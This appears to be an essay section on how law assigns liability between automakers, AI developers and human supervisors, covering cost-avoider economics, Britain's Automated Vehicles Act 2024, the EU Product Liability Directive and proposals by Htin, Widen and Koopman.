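An influential argument in law and economics is that the law should place a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* takes this principle from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who called that party the "cheapest cost avoider". Whoever bears the loss has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than it saves. The carmaker can be the cheapest cost avoider even when the driver could have prevented a crash by looking up from a phone. Drivers don't know in advance which moment will matter, so they would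 have to watch closely through thousands of uneventful miles, while the maker only has to fit a camera once.

### How the maker's share changes its decision

Suppose, with invented figures, that better driver monitoring would cost a carmaker $50 million across its fleet and prevent $200 million in crash losses. American courts often judge negligence by the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. The carmaker should install the monitoring under that test, but it would save only the part of the losses that it would otherwise have had to pay.

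| Share of losses the maker bears | What monitoring saves the maker | Decision at a cost of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | Declines |
| 25% | $50 million | Breaks even |
| 33% | $66 million | Adopts |
| 100% | $200 million | Adopts |

The *Benavides* jury put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla, which would be enough to make the maker add monitoring in this example. But the maker's decision depends on its average share of losses across all crashes, including those in which nobody sues. If victims brought successful claims for only half of the losses, a 33 percent share in court would come to 16.5 percent overall. Monitoring would then save the maker $33 million, which would be too little for the maker to add it.

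The table leaves out reputation. Crashes also reduce a carmaker's sales, and $30 million in lost profits would bring a maker with a 10 percent share to the break-even point. But drivers may dislike being monitored, so the maker would have to subtract any sales it lost by annoying them.

Insurance can weaken or restore a maker's incentive to install monitoring. If an insurer pays the claims and charges the same premium with or without monitoring, the maker gains nothing by installing it. The incentive returns if monitoring lowers the premium by as much as it lowers expected claims. Htin expects insurers to encourage safety in this way and to notice patterns of failure that a single company might miss or hide.

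Punitive damages can make up for a maker's small share of the compensation. If monitoring would prevent a 15 percent chance of a $200 million punitive award, leaving it out adds $30 million to the maker's expected losses. That would also bring a maker that pays 10 percent of the compensation to the break-even point.

Drivers may take less care when someone else pays, as the small-aircraft study suggests pilots did while they could still sue. In this example, monitoring has a net benefit of $150 million, so drivers' extra carelessness would outweigh the benefit only if it caused more than $150 million in losses. Closer monitoring also gives drivers less opportunity to be careless.

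A negligence rule might give both makers and drivers a reason to take care. Suppose another $100 million in losses would remain even with monitoring. If the maker must pay for all losses when it skips a justified precaution and for none when it takes the precaution, it would pay $300 million without monitoring but only the $50 million cost of monitoring if it installs it. The maker therefore installs the monitoring, and drivers bear the remaining losses. In *Automatorts*, Talley (2019) used an economic model to argue that several familiar negligence rules can cope with accidents between people and algorithms.

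This rule works only if courts can tell which precautions were worth taking and drivers can reduce the losses left to them. The experiments on monitoring suggest that drivers often can't, in which case the rule makes them pay for those losses without making the road much safer.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government will authorise cars that can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring them. The Act settles in advance who is responsible for how each authorised car drives. This "authorised self-driving entity" will usually be the car's manufacturer or developer, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

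Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), creates a new legal role called the "user-in-charge". The person in the driver's seat holds this role while an authorised feature is on and they are in a position to control the car but are not doing so. A user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the car drives, so they commit no offence if it runs a red light by itself. The immunity does not cover their own condition or qualifications, so they can still be prosecuted for being drunk or unlicensed.

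After a handover, the immunity still covers an offence that results from something the car did earlier, provided the person then drove as well as a careful and competent driver would have. Someone who takes over when the car is already swerving towards a cyclist is therefore not automatically guilty of an offence if the car hits the cyclist.

A car that needs to return control issues a "transition demand", which gives the user-in-charge a fixed period to take over. The government must set requirements for these demands, as far as it considers reasonably practicable, so that:

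- anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities
- the period is long enough for the person to prepare and then take control
- the car keeps driving safely and legally during the period
- the car gives another alert when the period ends
- the car deals safely with the situation if nobody takes over.

Tesla's "Take over immediately" message would not meet these requirements.

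The immunity normally ends with the transition period, so a maker might try to shift responsibility by having the car demand a takeover whenever the road looked difficult. The Act limits this by letting the user-in-charge keep the immunity for any resulting offence if nobody takes over and the car then fails to cope safely, as required. The maker therefore can't rely on the human as its only backup.

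Users-in-charge who rely on the immunity must normally prove that the feature was on and that the transition period had not ended, and they will need the car's records to do so. In a ministerial statement, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, Lightwood (2025) says insurers will also need time-stamped data to work out who is liable. For injuries to other road users, the insurer pays first and then recovers the money, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). This means an injured pedestrian does not have to wait while the driver and the maker dispute liability.

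The Act gives no immunity to the driver of a Level 2 car, however capable the car is. A maker can therefore still leave responsibility with drivers by selling an advanced system as driver assistance. But from 7 January 2027, the maker will not be able to advertise the car to British buyers as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous", according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). A separate offence covers publicity that would mislead buyers without using the banned words.

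Much of the scheme is not yet operating. An official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* labels the user-in-charge rules "prospective", and the government aims to put the Act into effect in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*. Permits for self-driving taxi and bus services became available in May 2026. In July, the principles for deciding whether a car is safe enough to authorise were still a draft, open for comment until September.

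### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive addresses a different obstacle, the difficulty of proving that a complicated product was defective. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless, and the directive extends this rule to AI and other software, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025).

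The directive also extends a maker's liability to defects that arise after sale while the maker still controls the product, for instance because it failed to supply a software update. Castaing described companies that delayed improvements because a change might look like an admission of fault. A maker that can update its cars' attention warnings remotely will now have to weigh that fear against the risk of liability for not updating them.

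Claimants get help with evidence in two ways. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows and, where appropriate, to present it in an understandable form. The court may also presume part of the case:

- It may presume a defect if the harm came from an "obvious malfunction" during reasonably foreseeable use.
- It may presume that a defect caused the harm if that kind of harm is typical of the defect.
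- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, it may presume a defect, causation or both once the claimant shows that they are likely.

These presumptions would probably help claimants more in some oversight failures than in others. A car that steers into a barrier, as Walter Huang's did, seems to have obviously malfunctioned. The case is harder if a car fails to brake for a crossing truck because its maker never designed it to recognise one. The maker can then argue that the car worked as intended and the driver was at fault, and the claimant might have to rely on the third presumption.

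Disclosure could matter more than the presumptions, as the dispute over missing crash data in *Benavides* suggests. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns companies that in many EU countries their communications with in-house lawyers are not confidential in court. Claimants might therefore obtain a lawyer's advice on what an interface should display, which is the kind of evidence that is hardest to find in America. Companies may respond by putting less of this advice in writing.

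The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (the EU corrected this from 9 December in the original text). Cars already on the road by then stay under the older rules, so it may be years before courts apply the new ones to many crashes.

Each country must also write the directive into its own law by 9 December. Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so by August 2026. Another twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven others had taken only first steps, and Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

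### What carmakers have promised

A carmaker could also agree to bear the losses without a new law. In October 2015, Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, announced that the company would "accept full liability whenever one of its cars is in autonomous mode", as Hanlon reports. This would put Volvo in the last row of the table, where it has a strong reason to prevent crashes. But the promise would not help a driver supervising Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, because that is not an autonomous mode.

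Other makers have been more cautious. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), Koopman told Congress about a company that would let customers play video games on the dashboard while its forthcoming car drove, but would not commit to being responsible if the car crashed during a game. Koopman did not name the company, but he linked to an article about Mercedes's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot.

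A promise to pay damages would not protect the driver from prosecution. JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), a commentary by Widen and Koopman, points out that a carmaker can't change criminal law through an owner's manual or a press release. An American court could still hold the person in the driver's seat responsible for a Level 3 car's mistakes. Widen and Koopman think carmakers should want legislatures to settle who is criminally responsible, because it is hard to sell a car that lets people read while it drives if they could be charged with manslaughter after a fatal crash.

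American buyers lost their only Level 3 option in January 2026, when Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot, at least temporarily, Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. The German outlet heise also reports, in *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*, that the revised S-Class no longer comes with Level 3. Its American version has a supervised system that Mercedes calls "Level 2++", and the company is working on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 miles per hour, according to WardsAuto.

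The change makes the driver watch the road again, which suits a company worried about liability. However, TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes it to rising costs, supplier changes and the narrow conditions in which Drive Pilot worked. A system that drives only on certain freeways in good weather may not be worth its price, even if the maker accepts all liability.

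### Designing for the operator's legal position

Widen and Koopman (2024) also drafted a law for American states in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle*. Their draft treats the software as a "Computer Driver", which is negligent whenever it drives with less care than an attentive, unimpaired person would. The manufacturer would pay for that negligence. Someone hit by a car that ran a red light could then sue much as they would after an ordinary crash, without paying experts to show that the software had a design defect.

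Their earlier article, *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), divides driving into four modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. Most problems arise in supervisory mode, where a manufacturer can cite the driver's negligence to avoid compensating people its car has injured. In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), Koopman proposes two rules to prevent this. The car must monitor its driver effectively, and the driver must intervene once a reasonable person would know it was necessary.

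The duty of care returns to the driver ten seconds after the car asks them to take over or they ignore its attention warnings, according to AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*. Under the draft law, a driver cannot be found at fault during a set part of the handover.

In the Card Sound Road crash, Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before impact, so under this rule that handover would not have made George McGee responsible. He might still have been at fault for other reasons, such as pressing the accelerator.

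A fixed period is easy for engineers to design for and for juries to apply, but it won't suit every emergency. The JURIST commentary notes that a car might prompt the driver to take over after putting them in a situation nobody could recover from. Britain's rule covers this case better, because it depends on whether the offence resulted from something the car did before the handover.

A related proposal is to make protecting the operator from legal liability a design requirement. Widen and Wolf (2025), in *Human Masters/Robot Servants*, observe that engineers design cars to prevent injuries but rarely treat a conviction or a ruinous judgment as a harm to prevent. Their example is a highly automated car sold as a way for drunk people to get home. They want managers, marketers, engineers and lawyers to agree at the start that the owner must not be liable for manslaughter if the car kills someone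 on the way, and then choose features that ensure this in every state.

Companies already design with lawsuits in mind, but usually lawsuits against themselves. Requiring them to design for the operator's defence could remove some bad interfaces, since a maker could not comply while giving a passenger a duty to supervise. It could also remove good features, such as a button for ending a robotaxi ride early. Some states count a person as the driver if they have even slight control over the car. In Gazetteer SF's *Robotaxis promise safety, but legal experts warn of liability risks*, Widen argues that such a button may therefore expose a drunk passenger to prosecution.

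The design that best protects passengers legally might have no such button, but a passenger who sees the car heading into floodwater would want one. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, provides for a stop button or something similar. Widen and Wolf propose changing the law as well as the car, with federal protection for owners and occupants. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that its passengers would not take on responsibility for injuries its cars caused, but like Volvo's promise, this statement does not bind a prosecutor.

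### Making companies prove that oversight can work

Htin's proposal, which covers hospitals, lenders and courts as well as cars, starts from a problem with the Hand formula. If a hospital buys an AI tool because it finds tumours that doctors can't see, no amount of effort would let a doctor check its answers. The doctor's burden of checking is effectively infinite, so failing to catch an error isn't negligent, and the patient may have nobody to sue.

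Htin would deal with this by requiring the organisation that deploys a system to design the work and the interface around what people can do. A lender's system might show when a case is unlike the data it learned from, and a judge might have to record reasons before seeing a computer's risk score. Staff would also have to practise handling failures, as pilots practise stalls. A deployer that skipped these steps to save money would be negligent if someone was harmed.

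One rule would require developers to show that people can oversee their products. After an unexplained harm, a court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer proved that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Htin thinks developers can prevent such harms at the lowest cost, because a one-time effort to make a model easier to understand costs less than having every user check it.

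Under the third duty, both developers and deployers would have to monitor their systems and report serious failures to a central database. Once a failure appeared there, other developers could no longer call it unforeseeable.

The weak point of Htin's rule is its defence based on standards, because a developer could follow every step of a risk-management process without measuring how many errors its users catch. The rule would be stronger if the defence required developers to show results, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers caught or the share of surprised drivers who braked in time.

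*Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) proposes using statute to shift responsibility from the people who supervise AI to those who design, test and govern it. Tschider is especially concerned about contracts that limit a developer's liability and effectively make customers supervise products they do not understand. A better standard of care does little for people who have signed away their right to claim, and Htin's three duties don't directly address this problem.

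### Objections to placing more liability on makers

Heavier liability could keep safer systems off the market. Suppose a driverless system would prevent $300 million in losses from human driving but cause $100 million in new ones. If the maker has to pay for the new losses and earns nothing for preventing the others, a profit of $80 million before liability becomes a loss of $20 million. The maker will abandon the system, even though the public would be $200 million better off. Buyers might pay more for a car that is cheaper to insure, which would return some of the benefit to the maker, but it would still earn nothing from pedestrians who avoid injury.

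This objection is much stronger for driverless taxis than for Level 2 systems. Waymo's lower crash rate suggests that delaying driverless taxis could lead to more deaths. IIHS found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, so delaying Level 2 systems would mainly deprive drivers of a convenience.

*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of research on self-driving cars, describes proposals to cap damages or limit the liability of makers that take reasonable steps to control risk. A simple cap could put the maker back in the top row of the table, where it decides against the monitoring. A limit that applies only to makers with good monitoring would avoid this.

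Uncertainty about liability can also slow adoption. Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020), in *Grounding the case for a European approach*, argue that liability rules influence which technologies spread and that Europe's existing framework delays innovation. They favour naming a single responsible party in advance. A maker that knows it will pay can price and insure for that, so a clear rule might be easier to manage than a lighter but unpredictable one.

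New rules could also encourage defensive design. If responsibility returns to a driver who ignores attention warnings, manufacturers have a reason to issue a warning every time the driver glances away from the road. Drivers would learn to ignore the warnings, as doctors have learned to ignore drug alerts, and the manufacturer would have a record of each warning. Koopman's condition that monitoring be effective is meant to prevent this, but a court would need a way to measure effectiveness, such as the share of distracted drivers who look up in time.

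Juries may judge with hindsight. Htin describes circular reasoning in which the accident becomes proof that someone neglected a precaution. The risk is greater with AI because engineers may not be able to explain why a neural network made a mistake, whereas they can find a sheared bolt. Marchant (2020) predicted that jurors would be particularly harsh on automated vehicles and award punitive damages more often, even if the vehicles reduced accidents overall. The first verdicts on Autopilot are mixed. One jury cleared Tesla over a fatal crash, while the *Benavides* jury punished it heavily.

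Better design can still save a company money when juries judge it with hindsight. If juries gave the maker in the table 33 percent of the blame whether or not it had installed monitoring, the monitoring would still save it $66 million by preventing crashes. The greater danger is that a company expecting blame either way will withdraw its product, or spend its money on warnings and records that might impress a jury.

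Rules set before an accident leave juries less room to judge by hindsight. A ten-second handover period does this for drivers, and an agreed list of drug alerts would do it for doctors and software vendors. The EU directive lets countries keep a defence for makers who could not have discovered a defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany's draft law keeps this defence, while Finland's leaves it out. The defence would be hard to use for a design that relied on constant human attention, because Mackworth and Bainbridge described the difficulty of sustaining attention decades before self-steering cars went on sale.
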